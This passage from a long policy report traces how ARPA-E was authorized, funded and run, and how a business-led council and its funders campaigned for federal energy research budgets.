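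Gordon answered that DARPA was "an organizational model; not a rigid framework". Van Atta's testimony gave him some support, because it showed that the armed services, DARPA's customer, often resisted what it produced. After DARPA decided it had proved the concept of unmanned aircraft, it took more than a decade and attention from the top of the Defense Department to bring them into use. This makes DARPA's situation look more like ARPA-E's, but it hardly improves the outlook for ARPA-E. A defense secretary can at least push the services to adopt something, but the Energy Department cannot make utilities buy anything, as Bob Inglis, the senior Republican on the energy subcommittee, pointed out.

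Inglis was nonetheless friendly to the bill, and one Republican on his subcommittee, Roscoe Bartlett, had cosponsored it. The four witnesses in April, including a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, all supported the concept but complained that Gordon was asking for far too little money.

### The America COMPETES Act

The Senate passed its own version in late April 2007 as part of a large competitiveness bill, the America COMPETES Act. The two chambers agreed on a common text, which also covered science teaching and authorized doubling basic research budgets over seven years. The House approved it 367 to 57 and the Senate by unanimous consent, and President Bush signed it in August.

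The sums became vaguer on the way from the report to the law:

| Step | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Academies' report, October 2005 | $300 million | $1 billion a year after five or six years |
| H.R. 364, January 2007 | $300 million for FY2008 | $915 million by FY2013 |
| Senate bill, April 2007 | "such sums as are necessary" | the same, through FY2011 |
| COMPETES Act, August 2007 | $300 million for FY2008 | "such sums as are necessary" for FY2009 and FY2010 |

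The law dropped the climb to $1 billion and the promise to cut imports by 20 percent, which a few hundred million dollars of early research could hardly have achieved in ten years. It kept lower imports as a general aim and added lower emissions, greater efficiency and American technological leadership.

Some provisions addressed critics' concerns. The director had to avoid duplicating the department's other programs, could not build new facilities for five years and had to stop programs that missed their goals. The Academies had wanted the director to report to the under secretary for science, but some people worried that the national laboratories would then get the money. Congress took Gordon's approach and had the director report directly to the energy secretary.

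The law also required ARPA-E to have at least 70 professional staff, which worked against the idea of a small agency. The Congressional Research Service later questioned this number, noting that DARPA had about 100 program managers for a budget of $3 billion.

### Eighteen months without money

Congress appropriated none of the $300 million, and the Bush administration, which still did not want the agency, did not open it. The president had given up little by signing the authorization, because it did not itself provide any money.

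Congress took two years to fund the COMPETES Act as a whole, not just ARPA-E, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Averting the Storm* (2010), and most of the money then came from the stimulus. Supporters kept up the pressure in the meantime. *Rising Above the Gathering Storm Two Years Later* describes an April 2008 meeting where about 500 people from business, government and elsewhere discussed the Academies' report. ARPA-E still did not get a budget that year.

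### The stimulus and the first call for proposals

The financial crisis led Congress to fund ARPA-E within weeks of President Obama's inauguration, through the stimulus law it passed in February 2009. ARPA-E's $400 million was a small part of the law, which gave the Energy Department $39 billion in all, according to a hearing transcript published by Vote Smart. ARPA-E already existed in law, which made it an easy place to put stimulus money and presumably helped its case.

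By then Chu was energy secretary. On 17 March 2009, three years after testifying for ARPA-E, he appeared before Gordon's committee to set out new directions for energy research (Chu, 2009). He began with oil imports, which supplied about 60 percent of the country's oil, and with the climate.

Obama announced the launch on 27 April in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences and credited the academy with recommending the agency. The department opened the first call for proposals the same day, before it had named a director. Applicants had until 2 June to send a short concept paper, and ARPA-E planned to tell them by 13 July whether to submit a full application. ARPA-E offered up to $150 million of its $415 million. Projects would normally last no more than two years, and at least 90 percent of the work had to take place in the United States.

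ARPA-E received about 3,700 concept papers. At $2 million to $5 million each, $150 million would pay for 30 to 75 projects, so at best about one applicant in 50 could win. A fact sheet from Gordon's committee, *Fostering Innovation to Meet our Energy and Economic Needs*, called the response proof of "a pent-up hunger" for this kind of research. The response showed that many people wanted funding, but it is weaker evidence of how many good ideas had been waiting for support, because a concept paper takes little effort and other sources of finance had dried up in 2009. ARPA-E announced its first awards on 26 October 2009.

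The agency still had no dependable budget. The stimulus money was available only until the end of September 2010. The administration requested just $10 million for FY2010, and the House Appropriations Committee declined to provide it.

### What made the difference

The Academies' report supplied the idea and much of the wording. Gordon told the witnesses in 2007 that he had "unashamedly plagiarized it". Its general message was not new. Physics Today's *'Gathering Storm' Report Urges Strong Federal Action to Save US Science* (2005) counted more than a dozen similar reports from business groups and others. This one had an advantage because four members of Congress with power over the subject had asked for it, and it gave them a list specific enough to turn into bills.

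The standing of the report's authors got ARPA-E a hearing but did not win the votes. Boehlert said that a proposal from the Academies deserved serious and respectful treatment, but he opposed it. He said the report was "written on paper, not chiseled on stone tablets". Raymond's dissent also let opponents cite one of the report's authors against the rest.

The competitiveness package seems to have mattered more. When Gordon proposed ARPA-E to the committee as a separate amendment, it failed on a voice vote. A year later the House passed ARPA-E by a huge margin in a package with science teaching and basic research, which few members wanted to oppose. Gordon had also replaced Boehlert as chairman in between, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the package. ARPA-E had met the most resistance in the House committee, so the change of chairman was probably necessary too.

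Oil prices help explain why Congress was interested in an energy agency. Crude rose above $70 a barrel after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and members of both parties spoke at the hearings about dependence on foreign suppliers. Prices do not explain the funding, however, because oil reached its record in the summer of 2008, when ARPA-E had no money, and had fallen by more than half by the time Congress funded the agency.

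The stimulus was decisive for ARPA-E's funding, supplying 96 percent of the first $415 million. The regular budget's $15 million would have paid for three to seven typical projects, with nothing left for staff. Appropriators might have given more if the stimulus had not come first, but their record in FY2008 gives little reason to think so.

The previous administration had refused to start the agency, but Obama's officials opened its first funding call about three months after taking office. Chu had been energy secretary for less than a month when Obama signed the stimulus, so he had little time to shape it from that office. His influence is easier to see in the launch, when an advocate of ARPA-E ran the department it belonged to.

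Foundations had only a small visible role before 2009. They did not pay for the Academies' report, although Peter O'Donnell, president of the O'Donnell Foundation in Dallas, sat on the twenty-member committee that wrote it. The Hewlett Foundation had helped to set up the National Commission on Energy Policy, which in December 2004 recommended doubling federal spending on energy research, development and demonstration. The Academies' committee used that commission's list of promising technologies to illustrate what deserved federal money. The commission's work contributed to the general case for energy research before anyone in Congress was debating ARPA-E. The American Energy Innovation Council was formed only after ARPA-E had chosen its first projects.

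## How ARPA-E selects, manages and ends research projects

ARPA-E gives one person, the program director, most of the say over a research program. Program directors are scientists or engineers hired for renewable three-year terms. They propose a technical area, recommend which projects to fund in it and oversee the teams. The agency had 16 program directors in 2016. It expected to need up to 63 full-time staff in total in FY2026, according to the Energy Department's budget justification for FY2027.

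### From an idea to a call for proposals

New programs usually start as ideas that candidates for program director pitch in their job interviews, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Those hired spend their first 12 to 18 months developing a program while managing projects inherited from earlier directors. They look for what ARPA-E calls "white space", which can be a technology that nobody is funding at its current stage or a capability just beyond what engineers can do today.

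One early director spent six months consulting power grid specialists. Directors also ask colleagues elsewhere in the Energy Department whether anyone is already working on the idea. One director thought "blank stares" in response could be either a good sign or a warning that the idea would never work.

The director then invites outside experts to a workshop, partly to settle on performance targets that specialists consider aggressive but reachable. Some ideas go no further after the workshop. A director who wants to continue has to defend the idea in a debate with all the other program directors. ARPA-E calls this "constructive confrontation", a name taken from a practice at the chipmaker Intel. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. If the head of the agency approves, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals.

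For a 2010 program on electric car batteries, for example, ARPA-E asked for designs that could lower the cost of a battery system to $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage and store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Lithium-ion systems then typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E set aside $35 million and funded ten teams.

In another 2010 program, ARPA-E looked for new ways to capture carbon dioxide from power plants. The Department of Energy's fossil energy office had funded research on this for decades, so ARPA-E backed approaches that the office was not considering, including enzymes and extreme cold. The office later took on three of the program's 15 projects.

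Every three years, ARPA-E runs an OPEN call for proposals on any kind of energy technology, to find good ideas that fit none of its single-target programs. It has held six of these calls since 2009 and plans another in 2027. By 2015, OPEN projects accounted for about a third of its funding.

### Choosing among the applicants

Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages, so that weak candidates don't waste months on a full proposal. In its first call, ARPA-E received 3,700 concept papers, invited 334 full applications and chose 37 projects, or one for every 100 concept papers. Later applicants did better, and about 5 percent of the 10,227 concept papers submitted by the end of 2015 led to an award offer. The average was 11 percent in focused programs and 2 percent in OPEN calls.

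In the full application, a team must explain why no other funder will pay for the work. Outside experts typically score the application from 1 to 5 on potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, which counts least. Applicants see the reviews and can send a short reply. The program director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

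Directors do not have to follow the reviewers' scores, and often don't. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals to focused programs between 2009 and 2015. For each program, they identified the proposals ARPA-E would have funded if it had chosen those with the highest average scores. In the battery program, for example, ARPA-E selected nine of the 74 proposals in their data, so they set the cutoff below the ninth-highest score.

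Among 165 completed projects, 55 percent had scored below the line. Random selection would have put about 69 percent below it, so the directors' choices were related to the scores. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 points if ARPA-E had followed the ranking strictly.

Directors tended to pick proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a low score from another reviewer did little to reduce a proposal's chances. They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative" than others with the same average score. The second result is weaker evidence, because Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words and "creative" appeared in only 2 percent of reviews.

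Program directors have sensible reasons to depart from reviewers' rankings. Half the reviewers saw six proposals or fewer, so they could not judge how a project would fit with the others. The director of the battery program could spread the money across new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. Reviewers may also be biased against new ideas. The National Academies cite an experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. But they also cite a study of medical research grants in which projects with worse scores later produced fewer papers and patents, so ignoring reviewers risks funding less productive projects.

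Goldstein and Kearney found that, in the short term, ARPA-E projects from below the line were about as likely as the rest to publish a paper, apply for a patent or show commercial progress, such as raising private money. However, projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2017, but they used an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

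These results support directors' discretion less strongly than they may appear to. With only 165 projects, the main comparison for patent applications is compatible with a difference of 20 points in either direction. Nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Equal results might mean that directors recognize merit that reviewers miss, but they might also mean that scores predict very little and a lottery among competent applicants would have worked as well. Six years of papers and patents also can't test the usual argument for discretion, which is that a few huge successes will make up for many failures. The study does establish that directors use their discretion and that ARPA-E funds a very different set of projects as a result.

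### Managing projects and stopping them

After selection, the director and the team spend about 90 days negotiating terms. They work backwards from the result they hope for to set a series of milestones. Some of these are "go/no-go" points, where ARPA-E can end the project if the team has failed to meet the milestone. Teams tend to propose targets they are sure of meeting, and ARPA-E tries to push them "to the edge, but not over".

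ARPA-E's grants since 2009 have averaged about $2.5 million, based on totals in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026). In 2017, a first test of a concept cost under $1 million and took 6 to 18 months, while developing a prototype cost $2 million to $10 million and usually took three years. Recipients normally paid at least 20 percent of a project's cost, though the share was lower for universities and small companies. Some people told the National Academies that this requirement kept small companies and national laboratories away.

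ARPA-E's directors visit teams, hold calls with them and review their progress every quarter, rating each project green, yellow or red. A red project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The National Academies found that 55 percent of quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Red ratings were not usually permanent, but 66 percent of red projects were red again in the next quarter.

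Directors change projects far more often than they end them. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and on average ARPA-E extended projects by half a year and raised their budgets by $0.2 million. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget was cut produced less in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Directors seem to have cut the weaker projects, although a cut may itself disrupt a team's work.

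ARPA-E ends few projects early, fewer than its reputation might suggest. The National Academies counted 25 early terminations among what they called 440 completed projects, or 6 percent. Elsewhere they put the number completed by the end of 2015 at 234, which would make the rate 11 percent. The true rate is probably between the two. Nearly all the terminated projects had a red rating at the end, so directors seem to have stopped projects mostly for technical failure, as Congress intended.

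Directors serve three-year terms, and 70 percent of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found no sign that these changes did harm, and projects that changed director were more likely to lead to a patent application. This does not show that changing director helps, because the analysis adjusted for a project's planned length but apparently not for extensions, and a project that runs longer has more time both to lose its director and to file a patent.

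### What ARPA-E copied from DARPA and what it changed

From DARPA, ARPA-E took its flat organization, its short-term expert staff and its practice of paying outsiders to do all the research. DARPA also gave it the model for directors' freedom to choose projects and stop them. The differences come mostly from a smaller, less certain budget and from the lack of a military customer. The National Academies compared the two agencies in 2017:

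| Feature | DARPA | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $3 billion | About $280 million |
| Program managers or directors | Nearly 100 | About 15 |
| Outside peer review | None | Used as advice |
| Calls for any good idea | Always open | Every three years |
| Money for a multiyear project | Allocated year by year | Set aside in full at the start |
| Support for a whole field | Sometimes for decades | Budget too small |
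| Main customer | Defense Department and its contractors | No single buyer |

ARPA-E could not assume, as DARPA can, that it would have a budget the next year, so it set aside the full cost of each project from the current year's money. This protects teams from a later cut by Congress, but it means that ARPA-E can start fewer projects in any one year.

The lack of a buyer, which critics raised in 2007, is harder to fix. *ARPA-E and DARPA*, by Bonvillian and Van Atta, describes how DARPA helped create markets for its own inventions. For example, it paid for university research that led to the first Sun Microsystems computers, then helped chip designers it funded buy them.

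ARPA-E tries to make up for the missing buyer by helping teams find investors. In about 2011 it created a group of "technology-to-market" advisers, most of whom had technical training and later moved into business. Each team must write a commercial plan with an adviser before it gets any money. ARPA-E also holds an annual summit, which typically drew about 2,000 people in the mid-2010s. Funded teams had to attend, and the agency invited venture capital firms, banks and other government funders to meet them.

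Young companies, especially those that came out of universities, told the National Academies that the advisers were useful, but companies with marketing experience got little from them. The National Academies suggested making full commercial plans optional, and worried that a team might have to look for investors before knowing whether its technology worked. They had too little data to measure whether the advice led to more investment, and more investment would not show that a company had found customers.

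ARPA-E originally expected other funders to take over once a project had shown promise. It partly abandoned that approach in 2019 with SCALEUP, a program that gives more money to teams it has already funded. These teams have shown that their technology works in principle but have not tested it at a scale that would convince investors. ARPA-E ran further SCALEUP calls in 2021 and 2023 and has accepted applications on a rolling basis since 2024.

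*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the National Academies' committee, in its 2026 review, wanted Congress to triple SCALEUP's annual funding from about $40 million to $120 million. The committee asked for this money on top of ARPA-E's existing budget. If it came out of the existing budget instead, SCALEUP would take more than a third of the $350 million for FY2026, leaving much less for new ideas.

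### Legal protection and how the method can decay

Congress passed several legal protections for this way of working, including a separate budget line for ARPA-E and direct access to the energy secretary for its head. The head cannot run another office in the department at the same time. Congress also does not divide the agency's money among technologies. Franklin Orr, a former under secretary of energy, said that other offices face "deep scrutiny" of individual items from Congress and the White House budget office.

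Congress also exempted ARPA-E from civil service hiring rules, so it can recruit experts quickly and pay them more. As of 2017, the law let the agency hire up to 120 professional staff this way. The U.S. Code makes the head of ARPA-E responsible for judging programs by technical milestones, which gives directors legal backing when they end a project.

From 1977 to 2000, the Energy Department had a small office for novel energy research that, unlike ARPA-E, operated inside the normal hierarchy and under civil service rules. Its budget in the mid-1990s was $10 million to $11 million a year, and the department eventually wound it down.

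But good legislation was not enough at the Department of Homeland Security, where Congress created a DARPA-style agency in 2002 with a strong and flexible mandate. William Bonvillian told Congress in 2007 that it had "never been adequately utilized or implemented", because officials elsewhere in the department controlled the agency's budget and awards. Its budget that year was $38 million, about 1 percent of DARPA's, and for most of its existence the department limited it to conventional projects of moderate risk. ARPA-E has been lucky to have more supportive superiors so far, but no statute can guarantee that this will last.

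ARPA-E could also become more cautious through its hiring. The 2026 review found that the agency was hiring more late-career people and people from national laboratories, and fewer who had worked only in industry. Lowry reports that a large majority of directors have never had a role at a startup. The first 32 directors were more varied, with 34 percent coming purely from industry, 28 percent purely from academia, and the rest from both.

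The requirements in ARPA-E's *Program Director* posting, a doctorate and at least ten years of research experience, may contribute to the change. Older directors may still be willing to take risks, and those who plan to retire afterwards may have less to lose from a failed program. The lack of startup experience seems more worrying, because many of the teams ARPA-E funds will have to raise private money. The committee recommended recruiting from a wider range of careers and rewarding directors for taking risks.

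Short terms also help prevent researchers from coming to depend on an official who then finds it hard to end their funding. A representative of the department's electricity office told the National Academies that its managers often stay for many years and build constituencies, which discourages open argument. DARPA had this problem too when its director reduced funding for university computer science between 2003 and 2008 because he thought the work was no longer risky enough. The universities protested that he was undermining one of the agency's great successes.

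Political control is a newer concern. The Energy Department canceled 345 projects across its science and energy offices in 2025, according to the EFI Foundation (2026). Setting aside a project's full cost at the start protects it if the next Congress cuts funding, but the department can still cancel it. Congress limited such cancellations for FY2026, but the limit covers only those made because of changes in goals or priorities, so ARPA-E should still be able to end projects that miss their milestones.

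Smaller budgets would also make it harder to recruit good directors. Several directors told the National Academies that they had joined partly because they could support about 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest companies. The president's FY2027 request would provide $40 million for running the agency and $160 million for projects, enough for about 64 average grants. ARPA-E would have to divide the project money among SCALEUP, an OPEN call and at most two new focused programs, so few newly hired directors could expect to start their own program that year.

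## Recruiting business leaders and paying for the campaign

ARPA-E had stimulus money only until September 2010, and its first projects were too new to have results that might persuade Congress to keep funding it. In January of that year, seven business leaders launched the American Energy Innovation Council to argue for the agency and for a much larger energy research budget. Two nonprofits staffed and funded the council. Over the next decade, foundations and later Bill Gates's own organizations also funded think tank reports and groups that sought support from one party or the other.

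### Seven executives and their staff

The founders were Gates, then chairman of Microsoft; Jeff Immelt of General Electric; Ursula Burns of Xerox; Tim Solso of the engine maker Cummins; the venture capitalist John Doerr; Chad Holliday, who chaired Bank of America and had run DuPont; and Norman Augustine. Augustine had led the committee that proposed ARPA-E in 2005, and Holliday, who chaired the new council, had worked on that committee's report. Unlike the committee, the council had no university presidents or Nobel laureates.

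Holliday (2010) said in *Testimony for the House Committee on Science and Technology* that the Bipartisan Policy Center and the ClimateWorks Foundation funded and staffed the council. Four former Senate majority leaders, two from each party, had founded the center in 2007. ClimateWorks makes grants to groups that work on climate policy. The council's staff read dozens of reports and interviewed about a hundred experts.

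The scientists were on a technical review panel of twelve, chaired by Maxine Savitz, a former Honeywell manager. The reviewers included David Garman, who had been under secretary of energy in the Bush administration, and Ernest Moniz of MIT and Franklin Orr of Stanford, who later became President Obama's energy secretary and an under secretary of energy. The council is unlikely to have planned this, but it meant that some of the people who later ran the department had already worked on the council's proposals.

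The American Energy Innovation Council made five recommendations in June 2010:

- Congress should create an Energy Strategy Board outside the government to write a national energy plan.
- The government should spend $16 billion a year on energy innovation.
- It should concentrate researchers in well-funded centers of excellence.
- ARPA-E should get $1 billion a year.
- A New Energy Challenge Program should build the first full-size plants of new types, with $20 billion over ten years from a single appropriation.

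The council wrote that without the $16 billion its other recommendations "will not matter much". It also wanted multiyear commitments and a program run by an independent corporation, to protect the money from yearly politics. These protections may have been harder to win than the $16 billion, because appropriators would have had to give up much of their control over the spending.

### The launch

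The two host organizations tested their message before they named the group. Widmeyer Communications, a public relations firm, describes focus groups of Republicans and independents in its account of its work for the American Energy Innovation Council. Participants wanted to hear from leading innovators and business people, and they preferred a hopeful message to a gloomy one. They also wanted a name built on "America", "Energy" and "Innovation". Widmeyer had about four months to get from the idea to the announcement.

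On 10 June 2010 the executives presented their plan at the Newseum, a museum near the Capitol that was convenient for congressional staff and had a television studio. Widmeyer had filmed each of them separately and bought advertisements in the *Washington Post* and the Capitol Hill newspapers stating that Americans spent more on potato chips than the country spent on clean energy research. The comparison was memorable, but no more useful for choosing the right budget than the comparisons with drug companies.

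The executives went to the White House the same day. Jason Grumet of the Bipartisan Policy Center and Hal Harvey of ClimateWorks went with them, according to the blog post *President Obama Meets With Business Leaders on Energy* (2010). They met during the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, while the Senate was considering a climate bill. Electricity Forum's *Obama to meet with Gates, GE's Immelt* reported that the executives talked about dependence on oil and warned that the United States could lose its lead in clean technology to China. The executives also met senior members of the House and Senate.

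A week later Gates (2010) thanked Obama by letter and wrote that the group had left "optimistic". He found it especially helpful that so many senior officials had attended. The letter confirms that the executives got the attention of Obama and his staff within hours of publishing a report, but a thank-you letter is poor evidence that Obama agreed to anything.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu used the council's work in a speech at the National Press Club that November. Widmeyer claims that Chu recommended $16 billion a year on behalf of his department. Chu's slides (2010) list the seven executives as authors and quote their report, so he may only have been presenting their figure. Either way, when arguing for a larger budget, Chu could now cite the head of General Electric instead of his own department.

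### Later reports and the turn to energy companies

The center alone was hosting and staffing the council by the time of its second report, in September 2011, although ClimateWorks still gave money. AIP's *Council Calls for Action on Clean Energy Agenda* (2011) describes the council's new requests for a government-wide energy review every four years and for "ARPA-izing" more of the Energy Department by giving other offices some of ARPA-E's powers and methods. The council's reduced request of $300 million for ARPA-E was still more than the $180 million the House had passed for the coming year or the $250 million a Senate committee had recommended.

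In its third report, in 2015, the council graded Congress and the administration on how well they had followed its earlier recommendations. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC's American Energy Innovation Council Releases Recommendations* called the result "a mixed record". The council went back to asking for $1 billion for ARPA-E and repeated its request for $16 billion. MIT Technology Review's *U.S. Commitment to Energy Research Still Insufficient, Say Business Leaders* noted that several recommendations were identical to those of five years before.

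The American Energy Innovation Council's membership had changed by the time it published *The Power of Innovation* (2017). Burns, Immelt, and Solso's successor at Cummins had moved to emeritus status. The new members included Thomas Farrell, who ran the utility Dominion Energy, and Neal Blue of General Atomics, a defense company that also works on nuclear energy. In its 2018 report, the council added a more modest request to its usual ones, asking for at least $400 million for ARPA-E in FY2020. Holliday, by then chairman of the oil company Shell, spoke for the council in its press release, *Top Business Leaders Issue New Roadmap for Federal Clean Energy R&D Funding*.

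The American Energy Innovation Council (2020) listed eleven members in its February 2020 report. Gates, Doerr and Augustine were still members. Three others ran the utilities Dominion, Southern and Xcel, and a fourth was Holliday of Shell, so the group could no longer describe its members as "not primarily in the energy field", as it had in 2010.

Its requests had also moved towards later stages of development. Six of the nine recommendations in 2020 were about demonstration and deployment, including tax provisions, government purchasing and a stronger loan office at the Energy Department. The council acknowledged that people often asked where a tripled budget would go, and answered that it would fund "demonstration and deployment projects".

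Utility executives were useful allies because ARPA-E had no buyer of its own, and utilities would have to buy many of the new technologies. In the American Energy Innovation Council's *New Report from Leading CEOs Identifies Path for Congress on Energy Innovation*, Ben Fowke of Xcel explained that his company could not reach its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2050 without technology that did not yet exist, which was close to a customer telling Congress what it needed. But utilities spent very little on research themselves, so members of Congress could fairly have asked Fowke and his colleagues why the public should pay first.

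The American Energy Innovation Council's last major publication of this kind, *AEIC 2023 U.S. Energy Innovation Report Card* (2023), was more positive. In it, the council wrote that four laws passed since 2020 had together "realized" its policy vision. Innovation has since become one of several subjects its host works on. Giving Green's *Bipartisan Policy Center* (2025) lists it alongside permits for energy projects, trade, and the energy needs of artificial intelligence.

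### Choosing the messenger, the argument and the host

After 2006, it made sense for executives to lead the campaign with scientists supporting them, because the Academies' standing had won ARPA-E a hearing but not the votes. Executives could more credibly deny that they wanted grants for their own laboratories, and they could say from experience what private companies would not finance. The drawback, which was obvious to reporters, was that business leaders were asking for government help. *Corporate Studs Unite* (Tong 2011) introduced the council's second report with a joke in which titans of the private sector walk into a room and do just that.

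The focus groups are weak evidence for the choice because the sponsors commissioned them, and Widmeyer's summary omits the number of participants and the questions. The White House meeting is better evidence that executives can get access, though Gates could probably have met the president without a council.

The council's main argument in 2010 and 2018 was American competitiveness, with energy security and the environment as further reasons. In 2020 it emphasized climate change much more and presented its plan as a way to reach net-zero emissions. It saw an opening in Congress, where the Senate energy committee had approved 28 innovation bills with bipartisan support. Competitiveness appeals to more legislators, but it is a poor guide to which research to fund, since better oil drilling also makes the country more competitive. The climate argument makes priorities clearer, but a hostile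 administration can reject it more easily.

The council supported a price on carbon emissions without endorsing a method, according to Xconomy (2011). Holliday was vaguer in his testimony, mentioning a carbon price or cap as one possible policy among several. Avoiding a detailed commitment suited the council's host, which worked with both parties, and let the council outlast the failure of the climate bill in 2010. But it also meant that the council put little pressure on Congress for policies that would create demand for new technology, even though the council insisted in its own report that innovation "without implementation has no value".

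A cross-party host also made the council's reports easy for others to cite. The *Coalition Letter* from CRES, a Republican-leaning clean energy group, called for more research funding and cited the 2020 report. Its signers included the US Chamber of Commerce, the United Steelworkers, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Few of them would have signed a letter based on one party's platform.

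Partisan groups can take a different approach by appealing to people who share their politics. ClearPath, founded by the businessman Jay Faison, makes the case for clean energy to Republicans as fellow conservatives and emphasizes nuclear power and carbon capture. Faison had joined the council by 2020, so the campaign could use both approaches.

### Who paid for what

The council's own budget is hard to determine because it was a project of other organizations. Holliday named the two funders but not the amount they gave. ClimateWorks' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2011) reports $15.5 million in grants for research and special projects that year and lists the council first among them. That total also covered separate work at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a project on short-lived pollutants such as methane, and support for news coverage of climate science, so the council's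 share was probably small.

The Hewlett Foundation, which had helped to set up ClimateWorks, provides more detail. It publishes a page for each grant, including *Bipartisan Policy Center* (2017) and pages for grants to the center in 2009, 2010, 2013 and 2014. Kindora's *Breakthrough Energy Action Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists grants by the advocacy arm of Breakthrough Energy, the network Gates founded in 2015. Kindora's figures are less certain than Hewlett's.

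| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | $6,288,000 | Federal climate policy and the National Commission on Energy Policy |
| November 2010 | Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | $2,000,000 | The same commission |
| November 2013 | Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | $1,000,000 | Energy project |
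| September 2014 | Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | $1,250,000 | Energy project |
| August 2017 | Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | $150,000 | Work with the council on the value of federal energy research |
| November 2017 | Hewlett Foundation | ClimateWorks | $590,000 | Strategy for energy innovation and carbon removal |
| 2024 | Breakthrough Energy Action | ClearPath Action | $1,750,000 | Policy implementation |
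| 2025 | Breakthrough Energy Action | ClearPath Action | $1,919,000 | Policy development |

Only the $150,000 grant names the council. The five grants to the center add up to $10.7 million, but most of that money was for climate and energy policy in general. The 2009 grant ran for twelve months that included the council's launch and may have paid for some of the same staff, but it would be wrong to count all $6.3 million as the cost of campaigning for research.

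Industry also gave to the center. DeSmog's *Bipartisan Policy Center* lists $1.04 million from the Nuclear Energy Institute and $12.6 million from the Hewlett Foundation. DeSmog is critical of the fossil fuel industry and has not verified every entry.

Breakthrough Energy Action has paid for advocacy aimed at both parties. Besides the money for ClearPath Action, Kindora lists $745,000 for the Rainey Center Freedom Project to work on bipartisan climate innovation. It also lists $4 million for Climate Power and $850,000 for Building Back Together, two groups allied with Democrats. These grants cover much more of climate policy than research budgets.

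Think tank reports usually name their funders without giving amounts. *Energizing America*, a 2020 proposal by Sivaram and colleagues to triple the budget, lists three funders in its acknowledgments but not how much each gave. Breakthrough Energy supported the report, the Hewlett Foundation supported Columbia University's energy center, and the Spitzer Trust supported the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank where two of the five authors worked.

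The same funders and advisers appear repeatedly. IHS Markit and Energy Futures Initiative's *Advancing the Landscape of Clean Energy Innovation* (2019) was a joint project with Breakthrough Energy, and a Hewlett program officer sat on its advisory committee. Moniz, who had been a reviewer for the council, founded the Energy Futures Initiative after leaving the government. Kelly Sims Gallagher, whose budget database campaigners use, advised on the 2019 study and had helped with the council's 2010 report.

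IHS Markit and the Energy Futures Initiative state that they alone are responsible for their conclusions, and there is no evidence that a funder dictated any of these reports. However, the reports are better read as the work of one well-connected community than as the work of several independent groups that reached the same view, which is how they might have looked to a member of Congress who received all of them.

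### What tax law allows

Tax law restricts lobbying, including on appropriations bills, but leaves nonprofit organizations free to engage in general advocacy.

The limits depend on the kind of organization:

| Organization | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Private foundation, such as Hewlett | Pay for research and education. It owes a penalty tax of 20 percent on money it spends on lobbying, and 100 percent if it does not correct the mistake |
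| Public charity, such as the Bipartisan Policy Center or ClimateWorks | Lobby within limits |
| Social welfare organization, such as Bipartisan Policy Center Action | Lobby without a limit, but donors get no tax deduction |
| Individual or ordinary company | Pay for lobbying without these limits, but not as a charitable gift |

Public charities can choose to have a formula set their lobbying limit. They may then spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything above that, to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could use $250,000 for lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $62,500, could go to urging the public to contact legislators.

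A private foundation can support a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can give general support, or it can pay for the non-lobbying part of a project. If a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation may contribute up to $400,000.

The law also exempts nonpartisan analysis, which may reach a firm conclusion if it presents the facts fully enough for readers to form their own. Giving technical advice at a committee's written request is not lobbying either. Most of what the council did in public, such as publishing reports and testifying, could fall under these exemptions. They also explain the careful wording of the grants. Hewlett paid the center in 2017 to "educate decision-makers", and ClimateWorks wrote that the council had "advised" Congress and the White House.

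Campaigners set up a second organization to lobby openly. The center says its affiliate, Bipartisan Policy Center Action, engages in "aggressive advocacy" to get policies enacted. Grantable's *Bipartisan Policy Center Action Inc* lists $711,000 from the Peterson Solutions Fund in 2024, $275,000 from the Business Roundtable over two years and a grant from a Breakthrough Energy organization. Such affiliates do not have to name their donors publicly, so outsiders can trace the money only when a donor is itself a nonprofit that reports its grants. As a result, the public record of campaign spending is least complete for lobbying.

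### Gates and Mission Innovation

Gates took the argument for public research to other governments in 2015. France was preparing to host that year's climate conference, and President Hollande wanted private investors to take part. Gates says he replied that investors would be easier to recruit if governments promised more money for research, because companies need a supply of new ideas to invest in.

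In Paris on 30 November 2015, twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and India, launched Mission Innovation and pledged to double their spending on clean energy research within five years. The same day, Gates announced the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, a group of more than two dozen wealthy investors who said they would put money into young energy companies from the participating countries.

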